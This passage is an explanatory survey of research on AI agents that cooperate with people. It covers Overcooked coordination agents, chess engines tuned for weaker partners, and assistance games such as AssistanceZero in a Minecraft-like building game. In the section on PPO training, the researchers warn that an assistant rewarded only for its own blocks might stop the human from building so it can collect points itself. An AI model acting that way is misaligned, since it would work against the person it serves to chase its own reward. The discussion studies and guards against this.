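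People nevertheless rated the CEC agents as better partners than the E3T agents. They found the CEC agents more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them least often. A version of CEC with extra training in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher than E3T (p < .01). Jha and colleagues suggest that the CEC agents gave way to people even when the person's plan was poor, which would explain both the good ratings and the lower score. The higher-scoring agent might be preferable where output matters most, but people who can choose whether to use a helper may care more that it stays out of their way.

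The choice of training kitchens can matter too. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), a program picks the kitchens as training proceeds. Agents paired with an imitation of human play did better when the program had picked kitchens by the score earned in them rather than by regret. Regret may therefore be a good guide for choosing partners, as in GOAT, but not kitchens.

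### Varying both, and predicting what happens next

Training in many kitchens does not remove the problem of conventions. Zhang and colleagues show this with a foraging game in which two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two places. CEC agents could handle changes in where the places were, but they scored lower with partners from other training runs. In Counter Circuit, agents from different runs also behaved differently in the same situation. When holding an onion, some moved left while others turned to the pot above them.

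Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both the partner and the kitchen in a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several partners by self-play across many kitchens and, as in fictitious co-play, keep early, middle and late versions of each. They then train the final agent C with partners from this pool, again across many kitchens. Its objective is

average of S(C, p) over partners p and kitchens m − λ × prediction error.

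The last term comes from an additional task, weighted by λ. At each step, the agent must predict the kitchen's next state from what it has seen so far and the action it is about to take. The next state also depends on what the partner does, so the agent cannot predict it well without some implicit model of the partner. Jha and colleagues had also tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, without much success. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task, scores with new partners clearly fell.

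In their human study, the researchers randomly assigned 73 participants to Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one 200-step game with each of six types of agent, in random order. CECP earned a significantly higher average score than the other five, although four of these had trained in the test kitchens and CECP had not. Participants also rated it as the most adaptable, and as less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. But the study did not include GOAT or E3T, which had earned the best scores with human partners in the two earlier studies, so it is still unclear which of the three works best with people.

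CECP's internal states carry information about the partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from these states whether the partner was an early, middle or late version. Its accuracy was above chance throughout and improved as the game went on. The same test on a CEC agent did not show this. When they applied the classifier to games with people, those it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked on average, though the relationship was weak.

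An agent can hold such information without using it, which Moghaddam and Alipour call the "action gap" in language models. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared CECP's actions in the same situation with partners of different skill. In one case, the agent held an onion, the upper pot needed one more and the nearer pot needed two. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearer pot, since the partner could be expected to bring the last onion. With a weak partner, it more often used the upper pot and made sure of one soup. In all five original kitchens, its actions depended on the partner's skill. However, the information is coarse, since it covers the partner's general skill but includes little about what the partner intends to do next.

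### What people bring to the partnership

The methods above treat the human partner mainly as a source of variation that the agent must learn to handle. But people also adapt, and they already have ways of working with strangers. Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) prove in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* that an agent can need much less training data if it uses both facts.

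One paper studies two players with private preferences who play a simple game many times. It assumes that people adapt, meaning that with any partner, a person does nearly as well over time as she could have by sticking to any single action. It also assumes that people share conventions, so that two members of the human population soon reach an arrangement that is good for both.

Under these assumptions, an agent can imitate people for only the first few rounds, long enough to learn what its partner wants. It can then commit to a strategy that gives the partner a good result once the partner adapts by playing their best response to it. In the corridor example, the agent would watch which side the person prefers and then keep to it.

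The saving can be enormous, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If there are N actions and the agent imitates people for t rounds, the bound on its imitation error contains the factor

N^(2(t + 1)) / K,

where K is the number of recorded interactions. With two actions, the top of this fraction is 4,096 for five rounds and about 5 × 10³⁰ for fifty.

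Assuming only that people adapt, or only that they share conventions, is not enough. People who adapt but share no conventions may settle into a poor arrangement and have no reason to reveal their preferences. If people share conventions but do not adapt, they may respond to one wrong move by permanently refusing to cooperate, so the agent would have to imitate them perfectly.

Çelikok and colleagues therefore doubt that pure imitation is the right objective for an assistant. They imagine a team leader, Alice, who brings an AI assistant into her team. The assistant keeps assigning work unfairly, so her colleagues stop telling it about their constraints. It never learned to ask about them, because people rarely withhold them in the human conversations it learned from. A small error has changed how people behave and put the assistant in a situation its training didn't cover.

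The result is a proof about simple repeated games, with no experiment. In the second phase, the agent tries to "coerce" the partner, as Çelikok and colleagues put it, into a strategy that serves the partner well. This is risky because an agent that has misread what the person wants will commit to the wrong arrangement, and a person who adapts readily may go along with it. The participants who learned to keep out of the self-play agent's way in Cramped Room did something similar.

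### Short games in small kitchens

The games in the human studies were short. They lasted one minute in the study by Strouse and colleagues and 200 steps in the two most recent studies. In most of the studies, people changed partners after each game. This works for testing first encounters, but it cannot show whether a pair would develop better habits over a month or whether the person would tire of adjusting.

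Jha and colleagues can generate more kitchens than anyone could play, but the three studies from 2025 and 2026 tested agents with people in only three, and every study used Counter Circuit. The evidence that agents can work with a new person in a new kitchen comes from just two kitchens, both built from the same onions, pots and plates as the training kitchens.

The game also leaves out much of what makes helping someone difficult. Both cooks see the whole kitchen and cannot talk, and the agent knows from the start what earns points. Strouse and colleagues note that their method may produce poor partners if the reward does not match how people approach the task. For example, someone who wants to practise cooking would get little from an agent that takes over the pots to deliver more soup.

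## Chess: a strong engine paired with a weak partner

In Overcooked, almost anyone can learn to make soup within minutes, so a person and a trained agent differ more in habits than in ability. The gap in ability is enormous in chess, where computers overtook the best human players about twenty years ago and professionals now speak of "engine moves" that only a machine would play.

Many players look up an engine's recommended move but then cannot follow it up. The engine recommends the move that is best if all later moves are also best, but the player has to find those later moves alone. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engine evaluations often have limited practical value for human players.

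Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, tried to build "skill-compatible" chess engines, which play strongly but leave positions a weaker partner can handle. A much weaker player should be able to take over at any point and still do well. These partners take over from each other, as when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver, rather than acting at the same time like the two cooks in Overcooked.

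### Maia, a model of weak human players

Hamade and colleagues needed a weak partner that could play thousands of games. The usual way to weaken an engine is to limit how many moves ahead it searches, but the engine then makes different mistakes from the ones people make. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each with a different search limit, and checked how often each version chose the move a human had played in the same position. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of almost all players, including weak ones.

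McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg therefore built Maia. It uses the same kind of neural network as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing itself, but it was trained on human games from the website Lichess to predict the next human move. It does not search ahead. There are nine versions for players rated from 1100 to 1900, and each is best at predicting the moves of players near its own level. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. The average on Lichess was 1525, and a player rated 1100 was better than only about a fifth of the others.

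Maia imitates human players, as the clones in Overcooked do, but each version of Maia learned from tens of millions of games, while Carroll and colleagues had about 16 games for each kitchen. Maia's successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with a single network.

### Two games for mixed teams

Hamade and colleagues paired a strong engine with the weakest Maia and had the two play the same side in two variants of chess.

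In the first variant, a fair coin decides before each move which of the two teammates plays it, and they cannot consult each other. In the second, known as hand and brain, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia chooses the move. People also play hand and brain. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker partner, he often passes over the best move for one that suits the partner better.

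The opposing team paired Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, with another copy of Maia. The version of Leela in these tests played at a rating of about 3050, well beyond human level.

A made-up example shows why the best move in ordinary chess can be wrong for a mixed team. Suppose the strong engine must choose between two moves in the coin game. After move A, the team wins 80% of the time if the strong engine makes the team's next move, but only 30% if Maia does. After move B, the figures are 65% and 60%. An engine that expects to play every move itself prefers A. Under a fair coin, however, the two moves are worth

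A: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

B: 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 60% = 62.5%.

If the strong engine plays next with probability p, A is worth 30 + 50p percent and B is worth 60 + 5p percent, so A is the better choice only if p is greater than 2/3.

### Three ways to build a skill-compatible engine

The expector performs this kind of calculation during the game. In the coin game, it looks ahead to the opponents' next move and its own team's next move. The strong or the weak player may make each of them, which gives four equally likely combinations. The expector chooses the move m that maximises

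average of w(m, s) over s in {00, 01, 10, 11},

where 1 stands for a strong player, 0 for a weak one, and w is the probability of winning as estimated by Leela. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece. The expector needs no training, but it is slow and requires a model of the other players.

The tree agent searches ahead much as AlphaZero does, but with Maia's network in place of a strong one. It explores the moves that the network rates as likely and uses the same network to evaluate the resulting positions. It therefore accounts for its partner's habits without using a strong engine.

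To make the attuned agent, the researchers generated 10,000 games between two mixed teams of Leela and Maia and retrained Leela's network on most of them. The attuned agent learns how good a position is when Maia will make some of the remaining moves, whereas in ordinary self-play Leela makes them all.

### Better partners that are worse at chess

The table shows each engine's share of the points, with a draw counting as half a win. A score of 50% means the two sides are equally strong. Where the paper gives two slightly different figures, the table shows both.

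| Strong partner | Coin game against Leela and Maia | Hand and brain against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5% | 55% or 56.5% | 14% (coin-game version) |
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Attuned agent | 55% | 55% or 56% | 12.5% (coin-game version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three designs beat the teams led by Leela but lost heavily to Leela in one-on-one games. The tree agent had the most extreme results, scoring almost nothing in ordinary chess but doing best in hand and brain.

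Being weaker, and therefore more like Maia, is not enough to explain why these engines suit it. A team of two Maias lost badly (last row), even though no partner could be more similar to Maia than a copy of itself.

The engines played somewhat weaker moves themselves but helped their partners play better ones. Hamade and colleagues measured how far each move lowered the team's chance of winning. In the coin game, the expector lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, slightly more than the 1.16 points lost by the opposing Leela. But the expector's Maia lost 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's Maia.

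### Helping a partner or misleading an opponent

This gap between the two Maias has two sources. The expector can help its own Maia by leaving it an easier position, or mislead the opposing Maia by leaving it a position where a mistake is likely. To separate these effects, Hamade and colleagues built one version of the expector that could only help and another that could only mislead.

The helping version scored 57% in the coin game and the misleading version 62.5%, compared with 66.5% for the full expector. Misleading is probably easier because the opposing Maia may move right after the engine, while an opponent always moves before the engine's own partner gets a turn. The 57% is more relevant to cooperation with people, because a programmer or driver usually has no weak opponent for the machine to exploit.

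The attuned agent's advantage, like much of the tree agent's, came from steering the game over many moves towards positions where its team did better. The attuned agent did not measurably improve its partner's next move.

In hand and brain, the tree agent had the highest score even though it made Maia's play about 0.2 percentage points worse per move than if Maia had chosen freely. The expector improved Maia's play by 0.3 points per move. The tree agent seems to have won by leading the other team to play worse. When it forced Maia to switch to the move it intended, the opponents' reply lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 when Leela did the same. A good team score is therefore not enough to show that an agent helps its partner.

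### Partners the engine did not expect

Engines designed to partner with the 1100-rated Maia had mixed results when paired with the 1900-rated version. In the coin game, the expector still scored 53%, but the tree agent fell to 41.5%. In hand and brain, the attuned agent fell to 37.5%. Engines designed for the 1900-rated Maia scored above 50% with the 1100-rated version in every case.

Hamade and colleagues suspect that the engines designed for weak players make risky moves that only work if somebody blunders. The stronger Maia does not blunder in response. For these two levels at least, overestimating the players was safer than underestimating them.

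The researchers also tried 23 versions of Maia that each imitated one person. The expector used the general Maia closest to the person's rating instead of these individual models. Its median score was 53.3%, and it was clearly ahead with 18 of the 23. For one partner, which imitated a player rated 1650, giving the expector the individual model raised its score from 57% to 68%.

The expector designed for Maia scored only 44% when paired with a version of Stockfish that the researchers had weakened to the level of the 1100-rated Maia. The kind of mistakes a partner makes matters, as well as the number.

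The study's main limit is that all the weak partners were programs, so the engines will suit people only to the extent that Maia makes the same mistakes that people do. Hamade and colleagues left tests with human players to later work.

### When a person takes over

Two later studies brought in people, though neither tested the three engines themselves.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) had 21 members of a chess club play hand and brain with a 1500-rated Maia. Before each move, the person decided whether to name the piece or choose the move. Each pair played against a program rated close to the person. The pairs won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. These results don't show how much Maia contributed, because nobody played without it and weaker players had a partner better than themselves.

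The players' opinions are more informative. On scales from 0 to 6, they rated their trust in their partner at 3 on average and the team's cohesion at 2.4. They could infer the reasons for Maia's choices only from the piece it named or the move it made. One player wondered whether "maybe there's some deeper reasoning I didn't think about". Another became convinced that Maia was playing badly on purpose. An engine that imitates human moves can evidently still be hard for people to understand, perhaps because even a human partner would be hard to understand from so little information.

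Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, came closer to testing the interruption objective. They asked which move an assistant should make if a person will play the rest of the game. Stockfish chooses the move with the highest value under perfect play. Their assistant instead chooses the move a that maximises

Q_H(s, a) = the expected result after move a in position s if the person plays on.

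A neural network trained on 256 million positions from Lichess estimates this value for a player of any given rating.

In simulations with random positions, the assistant's move raised the win rate of players rated 800 by just over 2 percentage points more than Stockfish's move did. For players rated 2400, the difference was only about 0.3 points. The advantage also shrank as the assistant stepped in more often. With players rated 800, the assistant beat Stockfish even when it chose as many as half of the moves, but with players rated 2400, it did so only when it chose no more than about 5%. This decline is expected from the worked example, where move A becomes more attractive the more often the strong player moves.

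The human study had 20 players and 600 games. Each game began just after a move chosen by the assistant, by Stockfish or by a human in ordinary play. The person then played on against a program of similar strength. Among players rated below 2000, the assistant's moves led to significantly better results than both alternatives (p < .001). For the weakest players, the assistant's lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points. Above 2000, there was no difference between the assistant and Stockfish.

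This is good evidence that a strong move can be bad for the person who has to continue from it. But the benefit in a normal game is much smaller than 35 points, because Narayanan and colleagues used only positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points. That prediction was wrong for the strongest players, who could follow up Stockfish's moves better than the model predicted. The study also tested only one handover per game, and participants could not reject the move.

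It also does not show that a person and an engine play better together than the engine does alone. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026) separates these two claims and notes that there is little chess research on the second. In the coin game, Maia was on the team only because the rules required it.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A skill-compatible engine adapts to the weaker player. The opposite approach is to teach the player the engine's concepts. This seems possible in principle, because *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four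 grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces thousands of internal numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a vector v, a list of weights on these numbers. To find one, they compare a line of play that AlphaZero prefers with one that it rejects. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines, they look for the v that

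minimises ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of it throughout. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero, which leaves out irrelevant information.

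Many of the resulting vectors are useless or describe things people already know, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Can another program learn the concept?** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions involving the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. For the concepts shown in the paper, the student learned more from such positions than from random ones out of AlphaZero's games.
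- **Is the concept new to people?** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

One puzzle gives an example of such a concept. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

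Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before learning | Correct after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
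| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The improvement is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. Given how much the results vary between concepts, the standard error should be about 0.3 or more. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other positions from AlphaZero's games. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player may simply look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who search for unusual ideas all the time. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

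Even if the grandmasters did learn the concepts, this approach requires much more of the person than a skill-compatible engine does. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected that only players at the limit of human knowledge could learn such ideas from examples alone. The puzzles also tested whether a grandmaster could find AlphaZero's move, not whether they could win the game from there. A player rated 1100 might even be worse off for finding the move, because the next one would be just as hard to find.

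## A building assistant that is not told the goal

The agents in the kitchen and at the chessboard knew the goal from the start, but an assistant often has to work it out. Someone who wants help building a house has a particular house in mind, and the assistant may have to infer it from the person's actions alone. Researchers call this an assistance game, a two-player game in which the human and the assistant share a goal that only the human knows at the start.

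Earlier work on assistance games covered fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They see assistance games as a possible replacement for RLHF, which rewards an assistant for answers that people rate highly.

### The formal game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the game by these parts:

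- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the assistant, A_R;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which the human knows the true one, θ;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) that both players share;
- the probability of each starting state and goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

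The aim is to find a policy for each player that together maximise

expected sum over all steps t of γᵗ × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ).

The assistant cannot read the reward during the game, since that would give away the goal.

Fern and colleagues had already studied "hidden-goal" decision problems, in which a helper works out a person's goal, but they treated the person as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the person as a player in the game, which gives her a reason to teach the helper.

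Assistance games build on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour and usually assumes that the behaviour is close to optimal. A robot that adopted the inferred reward as its own would watch a person make coffee and end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to serve the human. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee in the quickest way does not teach the robot well.

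Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that concluded she preferred staples would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, although someone working alone would have reason to do so only at exactly 0.5.

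### Why an uncertain assistant watches, waits and accepts correction

An assistant that does not know the goal benefits from watching the person, because each of the person's actions is evidence about what will earn reward. If it already knew the goal, it could learn nothing useful from those actions.

Waiting can also be the better choice. Suppose a correct block earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and the assistant is 60% sure where the next block belongs. Placing it now is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the person's next move will settle the question, placing the block one step later is worth γ, the discount factor, which is more than 0.2 unless the assistant discounts the future very steeply. While it waits, the assistant can do work that every likely goal requires. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses the case where the person reveals the goal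 only later. The best assistant then balances expected reward against its ability to achieve a range of other goals. For example, it would not knock down a shed that the person may want to keep.

Correction works in the same way. If the person removes a block that the assistant placed, every goal that includes this block becomes less likely, and the assistant can expect more reward by changing course. But the assistant has this reason to accept correction only while it is uncertain about the goal. An assistant that gives one goal a probability of 1 will keep it at 1 whatever the person does. The same reasoning underlies the off-switch game, discussed later.

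### Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour

People make mistakes, so one action does not prove a goal. The usual approach is to assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that the chance of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / sum over all actions a′ of exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ)).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a in state s if the goal is θ. The number β measures the person's rationality. If β is 0, she acts at random, and the higher it is, the more reliably she picks the best action. The assistant then updates its belief with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed action under that goal.

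Suppose a builder wants either a tower or a wall, and the assistant considers both equally likely. A block on top is worth 1 for the tower and 0 for the wall. A block at the side is worth 0 for the tower and 1 for the wall. She puts her block on top. The probability of the tower is now

exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1),

which is 73% if β is 1 and 95% if β is 3.

If her true β is 1, she puts the block in the right place only 73% of the time, so an assistant that assumes a β of 3 is overconfident. Suppose it could finish the tower at once, gaining 1 if she wants a tower and losing 5 if she wants a wall. Finishing is worthwhile only if the chance that she wants a tower is more than 83%. An assistant with the right β would keep watching, but the overconfident one finishes the tower and loses about 0.6 on average.

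An assistant also does worse when it underrates the person, because it learns nothing from behaviour it assumes is random. In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot lost the least reward when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. When it expected perfect behaviour, it predicted the same path for many goals, so the human could not show it which goal she had.

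Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a case where a wrong first guess becomes impossible to correct. Two blocks stand on top of each other, and the human and then the robot will each add one more. The first possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 20% and the human, who wants it, puts her block at the side. A perfectly rational person would always do this for the first shape and half the time for the second, so the probability of the first shape rises to

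0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

The robot therefore puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had put her own block on top, the first shape would already have been impossible to build. If the robot starts below one third, she cannot get the shape she wants, no matter how rational the robot assumes she is.

Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot treat her action as a signal. If she had wanted the second shape, she would have put her block on top to avoid any doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had already found this kind of teaching and interpreting in the solutions to larger assistance games. Their method needs exponentially less computation than earlier ones.

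This solution depends on the person thinking about how the robot will interpret her actions. If she wants the second shape but happens to start at the side, the robot that looks for signals builds the wrong shape, while the literal robot would have built the right one. Lazarski and Fisac prove their result for a limited class of games and illustrate it in simulation, without human participants.

### Preferences or errors

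The Boltzmann formula allows for random slips but not for systematic errors, such as planning only three steps ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's preferences from her errors, however long a system watches her.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. At least three absurd explanations still fit:

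- She wants nothing and follows π whatever the rewards are.
- She is perfectly rational and values each action in π for its own sake.
- She always picks the worst possible action, and her preferences are the opposite of what they seem.

Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any sensible explanation also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. A builder who leaves a hole in a wall may want a window or may have forgotten a block. She may also hate houses but consistently choose the actions that build them. Further observation cannot show which explanation is right, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

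Choosing the simplest explanation cannot distinguish a person's preferences from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, reversing a sensible explanation makes it hardly any longer, and the three absurd explanations are among the simplest. A realistic explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify each bias and its strength, though Armstrong and Mindermann offer this as a conjecture.

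The result rules out inferring people's preferences without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Designers could build a few such assumptions into a system and have it learn the rest from data, for example by starting with a model of the person as a nearly rational planner and adjusting it to fit the person's systematic errors.

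Other researchers limit how much depends on inferring the goal correctly. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) treats the person's rewards and biases as two separate unknowns, and its assistant only gives advice, which the person can ignore. *AvE* (2020) rewards the assistant for increasing the person's empowerment (roughly, how much control her actions give her over what happens next), so it doesn't need to infer her goal. This keeps her options open, but the assistant has no reason to favour the option she wants.

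Laidlaw and colleagues found a practical way around the problem for their building game. They gave people a house to build and recorded what they did. Since the researchers knew the goal, they could see the errors. They had to assume that people were really trying to build the assigned house, which is reasonable in an experiment. In everyday use, there is usually no record of what a person wanted.

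### The building game

Minecraft is a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. The Minecraft Building Assistance Game takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. These choices amount to more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. Only the human sees the goal, which is shown as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the grid and the human's actions, and the two cannot talk.

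The goals come from houses that people built in an earlier study, with separate sets for training and testing. Both players earn 1 point for each block placed or broken that brings the building closer to the goal, and lose 1 for each that takes it further away. Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the house, such as digging out the foundation once the human has outlined it, but adding decorations requires far more.

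### Why standard reinforcement learning did almost nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The assistant trained with a model of human builders made by behaviour cloning, as in Overcooked. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the goal, but the assistant contributed 0% of the house when it could not.

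Laidlaw and colleagues blame the noisy rewards. Each reward depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about a hidden goal was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking a block tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to leave the blocks alone and wait, without ever using what it observed.

The best assistant trained with PPO built 7.2% of the house. It received an extra training signal for correct blocks and earned points only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might stop the human from building so it can collect the points itself.

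### Four predictions and a search

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, whose search requires the outcome and reward of each action. In an assistance game, both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero has to predict them.

It uses one neural network with four outputs, or "heads". From everything that has happened so far, they predict:

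- which of the assistant's actions look promising;
- how much reward is still to come;
- how likely each kind of block is in each cell of the goal;
- what the human will do next.

During the search, the program picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a likely human action and works out the resulting state. It then estimates the reward by averaging over the possible goals. If a block is correct with probability p, placing it earns

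p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

points on average. A block that is 80% likely to be correct is worth 0.6, and one that is 40% likely is worth −0.2. The program repeats this many times and looks further ahead along the better paths. The search results then serve as training targets for the first head, while the actual rewards, goal and human actions train the other three.

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house when paired with the same clone, and reduced the clone's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, so the advantage over PPO came from what the network had learned. When they removed the network's memory of earlier steps, so that it saw only the current state of the house, it built essentially nothing.

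The simulated human's policy is fixed during this training, and the assistant learns the best response to it. This setup is closer to the hidden-goal problem of Fern and colleagues than to the full two-player game. Nothing in the method encourages the human to teach.

### Eight models of a human builder

How well the assistant can help is limited by how well it models the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions, half of them solo and half with an experienced player as assistant. They compared eight models of human builders. Two learned purely from reward, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three were clones, trained to imitate the people in the solo sessions, the assisted sessions or both. The last three used piKL, which searches ahead for actions that advance the house but favours those to which a clone assigns a high probability.

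The table shows the two reward-based models and the versions of the other models trained on all the recordings. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between a model's predictions and the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes | House completed after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
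| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-based models build too well and predict people badly. The clone is the best predictor of single actions, but its small errors add up over a session and it falls far behind real builders. Adding planning to the clone, as piKL does, corrects most of this with little loss of accuracy, and the balance between the two is adjustable. When piKL followed the clone more closely, it predicted actions slightly better but built more slowly than people. With more weight on planning, it built slightly faster than people in the first ten minutes but predicted their actions less accurately.

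Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all of them. The assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the reward-based models did worst. The PPO model approximates Boltzmann rationality, so this result is evidence against using that formula alone to model a person. But six of the eight test partners were based on recordings of people, which favoured assistants that had trained with similar partners.

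### Results with simulated and real builders

In the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant trained with the piKL model in the table against two assistants that learned by imitation. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the goal hidden, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing code. The "fine-tuned" assistant started with the same training, then learned to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded sessions. Each assistant worked with the piKL builder on houses it had not seen in training.

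| Assistant | House completed | Human model's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated builder about 65 actions per house, while the other two saved four or five.

Sixteen people then each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. Nobody told them which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < .05, one-sided test).

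Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. It did this without being programmed to, because it treated the person's action as evidence about the goal.

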